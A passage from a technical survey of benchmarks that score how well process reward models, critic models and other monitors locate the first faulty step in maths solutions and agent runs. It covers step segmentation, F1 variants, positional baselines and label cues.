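Only the judges trained by reinforcement learning improved. Xiong and colleagues think that self-segmentation removes uninformative steps and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to them. Self-segmentation may also help because it makes the training data look more like PROCESSBENCH, where a model divided the solutions into steps meant to be logically complete. The test traces had the same boundaries throughout, so the experiment shows how better segmentation affects training, but not how re-segmenting the benchmark would affect a judge's score.

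### Messages and tool calls

The log of an agent run is already divided into parts. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* notes that when a prompt makes the model alternate between reasoning and actions, a PRM can score each ready-made step. But one turn may contain a plan, two tool calls and a conclusion about an earlier result, and a benchmark designer has to decide whether that is one step or four. Agent Error Bench, one of the tests in *GPRM* (2026), deals with this partly by using two scores, one for finding the earliest faulty step and a stricter one for also naming the module at fault. There is much less evidence about how the choice of step affects scores for agents than for mathematics.

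### One trace under four cuts

A division of the trace over-segments it if it splits one step of a reference division into several, and under-segments it if it merges several reference steps into one. Over-segmentation creates steps that can't be right or wrong. If a line break in the coat solution fell after "A cut of 25 per cent", the first half of step 5 would assert nothing. The error would be in the second half, so a monitor that flagged the first half would be off by one step. Under-segmentation can put separate errors in the same step. In the two-step division by cue words, the second step contains both the wrong sale price and the delivery slip, so a single flag covers both.

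We can see how the choice of steps affects scores by merging the twelve steps in different ways while leaving the four monitors' flags unchanged. A merged step counts as faulty if it contains a faulty original step, and as flagged if it contains an original step that the monitor flagged. A monitor succeeds here if the first step it flags is the first faulty one.

| Cut | Number of steps | First faulty step | Monitors that find it | A random guess finds it |
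|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 5 | A, C | 1 time in 12 |
| Pairs (1,2), (3,4), … (11,12) | 6 | (5,6) | A, B, C | 1 time in 6 |
| 1, then pairs (2,3), (4,5), … (10,11), then 12 | 7 | (4,5) | A, C, D | 1 time in 7 |
| Before "So" | 2 | (1 to 6) | A, B, C, D | 1 time in 2 |

Monitor B places the start of the error one step late, and monitor D places it one step early. Pairing steps 5 and 6 makes B's answer count as correct, while pairing steps 4 and 5 does the same for D's. Whether a monitor gets credit for a one-step miss therefore depends on where the pairs begin.

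F1 over all the steps changes as well:

| Cut | A | B | C | D | Flagging every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Pairs starting at step 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Pairs starting at step 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Before "So" | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Monitor C gets a perfect score under both pairings even though it misses step 6. Monitor B scores higher than D when the pairs start at step 1 but lower when they start at step 2, because B's two correct flags then fall in the same pair and count only once.

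### Comparing scores from different cuts

Coarser cuts make guessing easier in two ways. With fewer steps, a random guess at the first faulty one is right more often. The share of faulty steps also tends to rise, because one bad sentence makes a whole merged step faulty. In the example, that share rises from 33% to 50% or 43% under the two pairings, and to 100% under the cue-word cut. If the share is q, flagging every step has a precision of q and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2q/(1 + q), which grows with q.

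This makes it misleading to compare a monitor's scores on benchmarks that divide solutions into steps differently. The faulty GSM8K solutions in PROCESSBENCH average 5.3 steps, and the faulty ones from OlympiadBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems, average 8.9. A randomly chosen step would be right about one time in five on the first and one time in nine on the second. Lower scores on the Olympiad problems may therefore reflect longer solutions as well as harder mathematics. On Hard2Verify, which Wang and colleagues used to test their juries of language models, solutions average about 9.3 steps, of which 3.9 are faulty, so a randomly flagged step is faulty about 42% of the time.

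Dividing by the number of steps would not make these scores comparable. Zheng and colleagues found that many of the first errors in PROCESSBENCH come early, often within the first four steps on the two easier sets. Merging steps near the beginning of a solution therefore raises a guesser's score more than merging the same number near the end. Two benchmarks with the same number of steps per solution could still differ in how easy they are to guess, unless the scorer measures overlap in the text instead of counting steps.

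### Tests with moved boundaries

No published experiment appears to have moved the step boundaries in a fixed set of labelled traces, rerun a PRM and compared its localization scores. For *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues kept each benchmark's own boundaries so that their results would match the human labels. The calculation on the coat problem can't replace such an experiment because it holds the flags fixed. With the boundaries moved, a real PRM would score the trace at different points and might flag different text.

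Part of the effect on scores that rank whole solutions is arithmetic. If a solution has ten steps that each score 0.95, the product of the scores is 0.60. If the same solution is merged into five steps that each score 0.95, the product is 0.77, while the geometric mean stays at 0.95. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) treats this sensitivity to length as already known, and compares how solutions rank under the product and the geometric mean after a necessary step is deleted. Unlike moving a step boundary, however, deleting a step changes the content of the argument.

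The closest test of moved boundaries is in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), where a PRM guides a model's choice of continuation while it solves mathematics problems. The researchers varied the points at which the PRM scored the candidates:

| Where the PRM scores | Average number of steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| At blank lines | 7.2 | 79.9% |
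| Every 128 tokens | 4.9 | 77.2% |
| Every 64 tokens | 9.3 | 73.0% |

They conclude that the method is reasonably robust to the choice, though a loss of 6.9 percentage points is not small. The best result came with an intermediate number of steps, so it's unclear from the table how much of the benefit came from sensible boundaries and how much from scoring about seven times. The table also counts correct final answers, which a PRM can improve without locating any error precisely. A test of localization would need new labels as well as new scores wherever the second division into steps was finer than the first, because an annotator who marked a whole paragraph as faulty did not say which sentence contained the mistake.

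## How current benchmarks score the named step

Most benchmarks for error localization compare the step a monitor names with a labelled step and give credit only for an exact match. They differ in how they treat traces without an error, whether they count steps after the first error, and how they combine the results into one number. Several call that number F1 but calculate it differently.

### One answer per solution

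For PROCESSBENCH, Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions written by twelve Qwen and Llama models. The set includes 400 solutions to school-level problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH (competition problems), OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics recorded the position of the earliest error, or −1 if they found none. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed.

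A monitor gives one answer per solution in the same format, and two accuracies follow from the answers:

a = share of faulty solutions for which the monitor names the labelled step

b = share of sound solutions for which the monitor answers −1

F1 = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

Zheng and colleagues calculate the score for each of the four problem sets and then take the unweighted average, so the 400 GSM8K solutions together count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

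The ordinary F1 uses the same formula with precision and recall in place of a and b. The quantity a is a strict form of recall, since the monitor must name the right step as well as flag the solution. The quantity b differs from precision because it is a share of the sound solutions, not of the monitor's flags.

Suppose a monitor reads 100 faulty and 100 sound solutions. It flags 90 of the faulty ones, names the right step in 60 of those, and passes 80 of the sound ones. The last column of the table uses 300 sound solutions and the same rates.

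| Measure | 100 faulty, 100 sound | 100 faulty, 300 sound |
|---|---|---|
| PROCESSBENCH F1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary F1, counting a flag as right only at the labelled step | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary F1 for detection alone | 0.86 | 0.72 |

The PROCESSBENCH score doesn't depend on the share of sound solutions, because a and b are each calculated within their own group of solutions. This helps when comparing the four sets, since 48% of the GSM8K solutions are sound but only 24% of those from Omni-MATH. But the score is a poor guide to performance where errors are rare, because most of a monitor's flags could then be false alarms even if b is high.

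Because F1 is a harmonic mean, a monitor scores low if it does badly on either flawed or sound solutions. A monitor that always answers −1 scores zero, as does one that never answers −1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct passed every sound GSM8K solution but located only 15.5% of the errors, which gives an F1 of 26.8, where a plain average would give 57.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 44.4% of the errors but passed only 6.2% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 10.9.

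Between these extremes, very different monitors can get nearly the same score. The table gives some of the 2024 results, including both accuracies for OlympiadBench.

| Monitor | Errors located (a) | Sound solutions passed (b) | F1 on OlympiadBench | Average F1 over four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 15.0 | 71.1 | 24.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17.9 | 31.9 | 22.9 | 42.1 |
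| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 35.7 | 87.3 | 50.7 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o (critic) | 45.8 | 58.4 | 51.4 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (critic) | 61.4 | 54.6 | 57.8 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (critic) | 80.2 | 95.6 | 87.2 | 87.9 |

GPT-4o and the PRM in the third row are less than a point apart on OlympiadBench, but GPT-4o wrongly flagged 42% of the sound solutions and the PRM only 13%. Anyone who has to follow up every alarm would prefer the PRM. GPT-4o failed to locate 54% of the errors, but the accuracy a doesn't show how often it passed the faulty solution and how often it flagged the wrong step.

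Zheng and colleagues concluded from the 2024 results that prompted critics did better than most PRMs, and that PRMs trained on sampled continuations did especially badly on hard problems. The PRM in the third row, which they trained on the human step labels of Lightman and colleagues, did much better than the other PRMs.

PRMs have improved since then but still score below the best critic of 2024. In *LEARNING PROCESS REWARDS VIA REASONING STATE PROPAGATION*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM with 4 billion parameters that averaged 65.8. The strongest PRM in their tests, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, scored 70.5 and had far more step-level training data. o1-mini, an early reasoning model, already reached 87.9, so PROCESSBENCH probably has little room left to separate the much stronger critics of 2026.

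### Thresholds and votes

The two Skywork PRMs return raw scores, so Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on GSM8K and used it on all four sets. The GSM8K result is a best case because they tuned and tested the threshold on the same solutions. The other three results also measure how well the threshold transfers to harder problems.

They checked this by choosing the best threshold separately for each set. For Skywork-PRM-7B, the F1 rose from 53.6 to 54.4 on MATH, from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench, and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. Nearly all of the OlympiadBench gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of sound solutions passed rose from 31.9% to 48.1%, while the share of errors located rose only from 17.9% to 18.9%. The GSM8K threshold had been too strict for harder material. Even with the best threshold, Skywork-PRM-7B stayed far below the 50.7 scored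 by the PRM trained on human labels, so the choice of threshold doesn't explain its weakness.

A strict threshold rejects a larger share of sound solutions when they are longer, because a solution passes only if every step does. If a PRM wrongly rejects each sound step 5% of the time, independently of the others, it passes 77% of sound five-step solutions but only 63% of nine-step ones. Those lengths are close to the averages for sound solutions in GSM8K and OlympiadBench, respectively, so b would be lower on OlympiadBench even if the PRM judged single steps equally well in both sets.

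Gan and colleagues avoided tuning the threshold by always naming the first step that scores below 0.5. A fixed threshold keeps test labels out of the procedure, but it can penalise a PRM whose scores are in a sensible order and are only too high or too low overall. One of their baselines, trained partly on its own confident predictions, had an average F1 of 2.1. Because F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, at least one of them must be near zero, but readers can't tell from F1 alone which one it is or whether another threshold would have helped.

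A critic model's score depends partly on how its answers are sampled. Zheng and colleagues sampled each open model eight times and took the most common answer, but ran GPT-4o once with greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token). QwQ-32B-Preview's four scores average 71.5 with voting and 49.1 with greedy decoding, so it ranks above GPT-4o, at 61.9, only with voting. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average differs less, at 61.2 with voting and 58.5 with greedy decoding.

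### A label for every step

Scoring every step gives a monitor credit for finding errors after the first. For *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from Lightman and colleagues' data to include particular kinds of error. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels. Cases average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty. The nine categories include redundant steps, circular reasoning, contradictions between steps and missing conditions. One category contains only correct solutions, to test for false alarms.

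The monitor's scores become a yes-or-no verdict on each step, and two ordinary F1 scores follow. The negative F1 treats faulty steps as the class to find, and the other treats sound steps that way. The headline number combines them:

PRMScore = w₁ × F1(faulty steps) + w₂ × F1(sound steps)

Song and colleagues chose the weights to separate the tested models as much as possible. This makes the leaderboard easier to read, but the weights depend on which models were tested and do not reflect whether a missed error or a false alarm does more harm.

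Including both classes keeps a monitor from scoring well by flagging too many steps, but the score penalizes flagging too few less heavily, because about 84% of the steps are sound. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the sound steps and caught only 21.2% of the faulty ones, yet its PRMScore was 60. In the 2025 results, Gemini-2.0-thinking and o1-mini shared the top score of 68.8, although o1-mini was tested on only 394 cases. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 68.2, and three volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 cases.

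A monitor's score also depends on whether it defines a faulty step as the benchmark does. In one published case, the solution has to evaluate a product of sines, but the planted mistake is to use the formula for a sum of sines. The benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 as faulty. But steps 9 to 11 state and apply that formula correctly, and step 14 is right that the formula doesn't help with the product. GPT-4o rejected all eight steps and matched 15 of the 16 labels. Gemini accepted steps 9, 11 and 14, which counts as three mistakes even though all three steps are true. A monitor that looks only for false claims will lose points here.

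Scores of this kind are weak predictors of how well a PRM picks the best of several solutions. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs choose among eight candidates per problem and compared the resulting ranking with the PRMScore ranking. The correlation was −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The seven PRMs' accuracies at choosing all fell between 72.7% and 75.1%, so there was hardly any difference for PRMScore to predict.

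Two later results also suggest that how well a model picks solutions can be a poor guide to how well it judges steps. Gan and colleagues tested a model trained only on final outcomes. It nearly matched their own PRM at picking solutions (73.9 against 74.4) but scored far lower on PROCESSBENCH (37.6 against 65.8). In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, one new PRM beat a standard PRM on the same base model by 3.4 points at picking solutions, but its F1 over individual steps was slightly lower (61.0 against 61.5).

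### First errors in agent runs

AgentProcessBench, the set of 1,000 agent runs described earlier, has both kinds of score. Fan and colleagues labelled its 8,509 steps as +1, 0 or −1, and define

step accuracy = steps whose label the monitor matches ÷ all steps

first-error accuracy = runs in which the monitor's first −1 is at the labelled position ÷ all runs

A run with no −1 in either the reference labels or the monitor's answer counts as a match.

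Step accuracy pools the steps from all runs, so longer runs carry more weight. Customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench and question-answering runs from HotpotQA each make up a quarter of the runs, but τ²-Bench contributes about 40% of the steps and HotpotQA only about 10%.

First-error accuracy is a single average over all traces, faulty and sound, with each trace weighted equally. The hypothetical monitor from the PROCESSBENCH comparison would score 0.70 on the even mixture and 0.75 on the one with 300 sound traces. A monitor that never flags anything would also score 0.75 on the second mixture, but the PROCESSBENCH formula would give it zero.

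Fan and colleagues tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 78.3% | 55.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |

Step accuracy and first-error accuracy correlate strongly across the 20 models (0.90), but they can rank two models differently. With thinking turned off, Gemini-3-Flash scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.2-Chat on step accuracy but 6.1 points lower on first-error accuracy. Both gaps were larger on BFCL's function-calling tasks, where Gemini labelled 77.6% of the steps correctly and found the first error in 40.8% of the runs, compared with 71.6% and 58.0% for GPT-5.2-Chat.

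Fan and colleagues conclude from the lower first-error scores that finding the first error is harder than judging steps in general. The scores don't really support this, because the two measures are on different scales. To locate a first error at step 5, a monitor has to accept the first four steps and then flag the fifth. If it judged each step correctly 81.6% of the time, independently, it would locate the error in only 36% of such runs. We would therefore expect first-error accuracy to be well below step accuracy even if first errors were no harder to recognise than other steps.

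### The step that made a run fail

Who&When tests whether a monitor can identify the decisive step in a failed run. Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench. Runs from the systems assembled by an algorithm have at most ten steps, while those from the one hand-built system have up to 130. Agent accuracy is the share of runs for which the monitor names the responsible agent, and step accuracy is the share for which it names the exact step. Every run failed, so the benchmark doesn't test for false alarms.

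The experiments prompted GPT-4o in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake. In binary search, it repeatedly halves the log, keeping the half it judges to contain the error. The table averages the results from prompts that include the correct answer to the question and prompts that don't.

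| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 52.7% | 13.0% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Step-by-step | 30.6% | 20.4% | 33.6% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 20.3% | 44.0% | 6.9% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise their results as 53.5% accuracy in naming the agent and 14.2% in naming the step, but the two figures come from different methods. All-at-once prompting was best at naming the agent, and step-by-step prompting was best at naming the step. The researchers suggest that naming the agent requires seeing the whole conversation, and that language models struggle to find one detail in a long text.

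Combining all-at-once and step-by-step prompting raised step accuracy on the long runs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as all-at-once prompting alone. All-at-once prompting first chose the agent, and the step-by-step method then examined only that agent's steps. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero for all three basic methods.

Giving the model the correct answer to the question improved agent accuracy in all six comparisons but step accuracy in only three. Knowing the answer therefore did not reliably help the model find the step where the run went wrong.

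Scores for 2026 models are much higher. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five recent closed models:

| Model | Step accuracy, short runs | Step accuracy, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

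These percentages are multiples of 1/63 and 1/28, which suggests that the test used about half of the benchmark, so comparisons with the 2025 figures are only approximate. With 28 long runs, one more correct answer adds 3.6 points, so the order of the models on those runs means little. The rise since GPT-4o is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but the best model still named the wrong step in about six out of ten long runs.

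In the same work, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to pick out the faulty step. The probe was right far more often than the model was when prompted to name the step. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the probe got 47.6% of the short runs right, while no prompt got more than 14.3%. They conclude that the models have information they don't express. That may be so, but a probe trained on labelled runs can also learn where in a run the errors usually fall.

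### Sections and error categories

DeltaBench and TRAIL change what counts as a correct location. DeltaBench labels sections of reasoning, each of which can contain many small steps. This suits the long output of reasoning models, but the reader must still find the mistake within a correctly flagged section. If the coat solution had three sections of four steps each, monitors A and B would both flag only the second section, so the score would not reflect B's late start.

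TRAIL scores the location and category of an error jointly. A monitor that names step 10 of the coat solution but calls the slip a misreading of the problem would be marked wrong on the joint score, despite locating the error correctly. The joint score cannot exceed the score for location alone, and a low joint score may come from poor localization or from disagreement over categories. Readers also need the separate location and category scores to tell which.

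### Exact match on the example trace

The next table applies several of these rules to the coat problem. The first three scores use the reference labels, which mark steps 5, 6, 7 and 10. The last score uses Fan and colleagues' propagated labels, which mark steps 5 to 12, and treats every unflagged step as +1.

| Monitor | First flag | First-error match | F1, faulty steps | F1, sound steps | Step accuracy, propagated labels |
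|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (flags 5) | 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| B (flags 6, 7) | 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| C (flags 5, 7, 10) | 5 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| D (flags 4 to 12) | 4 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

Monitors A and C name step 5 first and get full credit, while B and D get none. B's answer is one step late, but a person who looked there would see the problem at once, because that sentence defends the false rule. It still scores the same as naming step 12 or flagging nothing. C gets no extra credit for also catching the delivery slip at step 10, which A missed.

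The rule also treats false alarms unevenly. A single flag before the first error loses all credit, but flags after it don't affect the score. D gets no credit because it flags step 4. A monitor that flagged the same steps except step 4, so steps 5 to 12, would get full credit even though the reference labels leave four of those steps unmarked.

PRMBench's two F1 scores would rank D differently from either rule. D scores higher than A on faulty steps alone, but when both classes are weighted equally, A averages 0.62 and D 0.58, because D accepts only three of the eight sound steps. With propagated labels, D has by far the highest step accuracy, but its first-error match is still zero.

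### Why benchmarks keep exact match

Scoring only the first error has advantages besides the easier labelling described earlier. It works for almost any monitor, since a PRM, a critic and a person can all give one step number. Nobody has to decide how much credit a partly correct set of steps deserves, and anyone can recompute the score from a list of the monitor's answers.

First-error match is also hard to inflate by flagging more steps, because it counts only one answer per trace. On the coat problem, flagging every step gives an F1 of 0.50 over the faulty steps, higher than monitor A's 0.40. Under first-error match, the same output counts as naming step 1 and scores zero. When a benchmark also scores sound traces separately, as PROCESSBENCH does, a monitor can't score well by always flagging an error or by never flagging one.

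These are strong arguments for using exact match to compare monitors on the same traces, as long as the labeled step is the one we want found. They are weaker if monitors differ in how far they miss by. A monitor that is always one step late scores zero on every faulty trace, even when scores are averaged over thousands of traces. Zhang and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting was the best of the three basic methods under exact match on the long runs of Who&When, but all-at-once prompting overtook it when answers within two steps of the label counted as correct.

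## What can be scored without reading the reasoning

An exact-match score means little unless we know how a rule that never reads the trace would score on the same labels. If the labelled step is usually the last one, a program that always picks the last step can beat a monitor that reads every line. If the correct final answer is known, a program can also detect that a solution is wrong by comparing answers, without checking the reasoning.

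### Baselines, lift and skill

A content-blind baseline is a rule whose output doesn't depend on what the reasoning says. Three kinds matter here:

- A random step is right with probability 1/n in a trace of n steps. Over a whole benchmark, its expected accuracy is the average of 1/n.
- A positional rule always names the first, the middle or the last step.
- An answer rule flags a trace exactly when its final answer differs from a known correct one. It can detect an error but can't locate it.

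On the coat problem, all three positional rules miss step 5. The answer rule flags the solution because £960 is not £880, but it does not identify the step where the solution went wrong.

Two formulas express how much a monitor adds to such a rule. Let a be the monitor's accuracy, p the accuracy of the best positional rule and b the accuracy of any chosen baseline. Then

positional lift = a − p

skill score = (a − b) ÷ (1 − b)

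Lift is the plain difference in accuracy. The skill score divides the difference by the most that anyone could gain above the baseline, so it is 0 at the baseline and 1 for a perfect monitor. Take five invented runs:

| Run | Steps | Labelled step | Monitor names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The monitor is right in four of the five runs, so a = 0.80. Always naming the last step is right in runs 1, 2 and 3, so p = 0.60, while the first-step and middle-step rules are right only in run 1. The lift is 0.20, and the skill score against the last-step rule is 0.20 ÷ 0.40 = 0.50.

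Picking a step at random would be right (1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 5 = 0.32 of the time, and against that baseline the same monitor has a skill score of 0.71. A skill score should therefore be reported with its baseline. The random rate is also about twice the 1 ÷ 6.2 = 0.16 expected from the average length of 6.2 steps, because any guess is right in a one-step run.

### Agent runs that end where the label is

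Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how well position alone locates the decisive step in a failed run. They recorded agents handling airline and retail requests in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service environment where success depends on the final state of a database. A program could therefore label the decisive step by replay, finding the agent's earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right final state.

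Most failed runs contain no such change, because the agent stops while it could still reach the goal. In one airline run, the agent looked up the customer's details and then transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation. Naagarajan and Streif label these failures at the point where the agent gave up, which is the hand-off or the last step that used a tool, so the label falls at or near the end of the run.

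The table compares the best positional rule with the best method tested on each set. The methods included a localizer that picks the step whose internal activations are farthest from those of successful runs, and GPT-4o as a judge.

| Set of failed runs | Runs | Best positional rule | Best method | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Llama 8B | 110 | last, 0.96 | 0.12 | −0.85 |
| Airline, Llama 8B | 34 | last, 0.88 | 0.53 | −0.35 |
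| Airline, Llama 70B | 39 | last, 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.36 |
| Airline, Gemma 27B | 27 | last, 0.41 | 0.44 | +0.04 |
| Airline, Qwen 7B | 47 | last, 0.15 | 0.32 | +0.17 |
| Who&When, short runs | 126 | first, 0.16 | 0.30 | +0.14 |
| Who&When, long runs | 58 | last, 0.12 | 0.17 | +0.05 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 120 | middle, 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

Always naming the last step was right in 67% to 96% of the Llama agents' failures. The same rule was right in only 15% of the failures of the Qwen agent, which more often failed by making a harmful change. The retail set shows why Naagarajan and Streif prefer lift to the skill score. Its baseline of 0.96 leaves almost no room for improvement, and the skill score comes to −23.

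A judge can get a negative lift by using a different definition of the decisive step, so the negative lifts don't show that the judges failed to understand the runs. GPT-4o tended to look for an early root cause, and on the 70B agent's longer runs it picked one of the first two steps in 18 of 32 cases. When Naagarajan and Streif told another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that the label marks the give-up point, its accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.85 on the 8B airline runs and from 0.05 to 0.31 on the 70B ones. Much of its original error had therefore come from the difference in definition, though it still trailed the last-step rule on both sets.

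In a larger collection of 596 failures, replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66, or 11.1%. The share was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on retail tasks. Naagarajan and Streif then scored the positional rules on confirmed failures alone. The best rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a randomly chosen step. They conclude that the high scores elsewhere reflect how the labels were written rather than how agents fail.

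That comparison rests on 38 failures, not 66. The interval around the 44.2% runs from 28.9% to 60.5%, so a real positional advantage is possible. The high random rate also means many of the runs were very short, which makes them a poor test of localization. The drop from 96% is still far too large to be noise. Naagarajan and Streif add that the τ-bench sets alone cannot show that attribution methods lack skill, because the labelling rule favours the last step.

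The length of a run also helps predict whether it failed. Across 660 runs, ranking by number of steps put a failed run above a successful one 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. On the same measure, Mistral-Small-24B scored 43% when asked whether each run had failed, and a detector based on the agent's internal activations scored 79%. Counting steps worked much better on airline tasks (77%) than on retail tasks (59%), so a detector's advantage over step counting can change with the domain.

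### Corrected results on other benchmarks

A baseline looks slightly stronger than it is when it is chosen and scored on the same runs. Naagarajan and Streif therefore audited 14 sets from five benchmarks by choosing the best positional rule on a random half of each set and scoring it on the other half, averaging over 2,000 splits. No lift in the table above changed sign under this procedure.

They also tested 30 pairs of a method and its positional baseline, adjusting for the number of tests. In six pairs, the method's gain over the baseline was still statistically significant after the adjustment, and in all six the method was a language model judging PROCESSBENCH solutions. None of the gains on agent runs in the table remained significant. On TRAIL's 143 agent traces, a GPT-4o judge never named the exact labelled step, although it came within two steps in 18% of the traces.

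The PROCESSBENCH result shows that the correction does not eliminate every score. Naagarajan and Streif gave two judges 200 faulty solutions from each problem set and asked them to identify the first wrong step in each solution.

| Problem set | Best positional rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| MATH | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
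| Omni-MATH | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

Both judges beat the positional rule on all four sets, though Mistral's gains on the two Olympiad-level sets were not statistically significant after the correction. The positional rule scores about the same on every set, so easier guessing can't explain the judges' much higher scores on GSM8K. All the solutions contained errors, so the test doesn't measure how often the judges would report an error in a correct solution.

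Published systems for Who&When do better than the methods Naagarajan and Streif ran. Six of ten published results beat the positional rule, and the best, from the RAFFLES system, is 0.52 on the short runs, a lift of 0.36. When Zhang and colleagues introduced the benchmark, the best result they reported for the long runs was 0.09, below the 0.12 from always naming the last step.

The score a monitor has to beat depends on which rules count as baselines. Always naming the second step scores 26% on the short runs, well above always naming the first, middle or last step and just above the original benchmark's best result of 25%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues measured far higher scores, 43% to 52%, for 2026 models on about half of those runs. Their probe of Qwen2.5's activations also scored far higher, at 47.6%, so it probably learned more than where errors usually occur.

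### Cues other than position

Some rules ignore what a step says but use more than its position, such as its length. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reports that picking the longest step located the error in about 20% of Who&When's long runs. The best of three basic prompting methods, using GPT-4o on the same test runs, located it in 14%. Each test set held only 29 runs, so the gap is just one or two runs, but the prompted judge still did no better than picking the longest step.

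*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found a stronger cue in Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When. Its makers plant each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step. Naming the final or second-to-last step, whichever suited the agent system, was right in 51.4% of the 6,257 text runs, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which read the runs. This rule was right in only 2 of the 311 runs from one system, ALFAgent. But ALFAgent's logs contain no reasoning after the planted error, so naming the last step with any reasoning was right in 310 of them.

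Training on such labels can teach a monitor to rely on the cue instead of finding the error. Xu and Gao fine-tuned two Qwen models on the ALFAgent labels, and both scored nearly 100%. Xu and Gao then filled the empty steps after the error with ordinary task-related reasoning, without moving the error. The fine-tuned models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4 and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. The original scores would have ranked the fine-tuned models, which had learned the cue, far above the other two.

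A simple word-based classifier that scored the text of each step in isolation found every planted error in the ALFAgent runs and 95.2% of those in another system's runs. Xu and Gao could not tell whether the mistakes were obvious from the wording of the planted steps or the planting process had left traces in the text. Either way, a monitor can score high on these runs without following an argument from one step to the next.

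Xu and Gao also show that a monitor can have a lift near zero and still find errors that the baseline misses. Lift equals the share of traces that only the monitor gets right minus the share that only the baseline gets right. On 168 video-agent runs, GPT-4.1 found 27 errors missed by the rule of always naming the last step, but missed 39 that the rule found. Its lift is −0.07, yet it was right on 60% of the runs where the rule failed. A positive lift is evidence that a monitor used something beyond position, but a monitor with a negative lift may have done so too.

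### Monitors that know the final answer

Yeadon and colleagues tested how knowing the correct answer affects a monitor. They used 237 solutions written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. In 130 solutions the answer is right and the reasoning is sound, and in 83 the answer is wrong. The other 24, described earlier, reach the right answer despite an error.

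Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all 237, GPT-5.5 argued against Claude's labels and made its own, and Claude gave a final verdict. The lead author then combined the physicists' and models' labels without seeing which source had proposed each one. For 42 solutions, including 16 of the 24 with a right answer and faulty reasoning, the final label is the lead author's own decision.

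Eight monitors, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, judged each solution under several conditions:

- Blind: the monitor sees the problem and the whole solution.
- Hint: it also sees the correct answer, described as unverified.
- Certified: it sees the same answer, described as known to be correct, with a warning that a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning.
- Revised: it gives a blind verdict first, then sees the certified answer and may change its mind.

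In a control for the last condition, the monitors were asked to reconsider without seeing the answer. In another condition, they saw the solution one step at a time.

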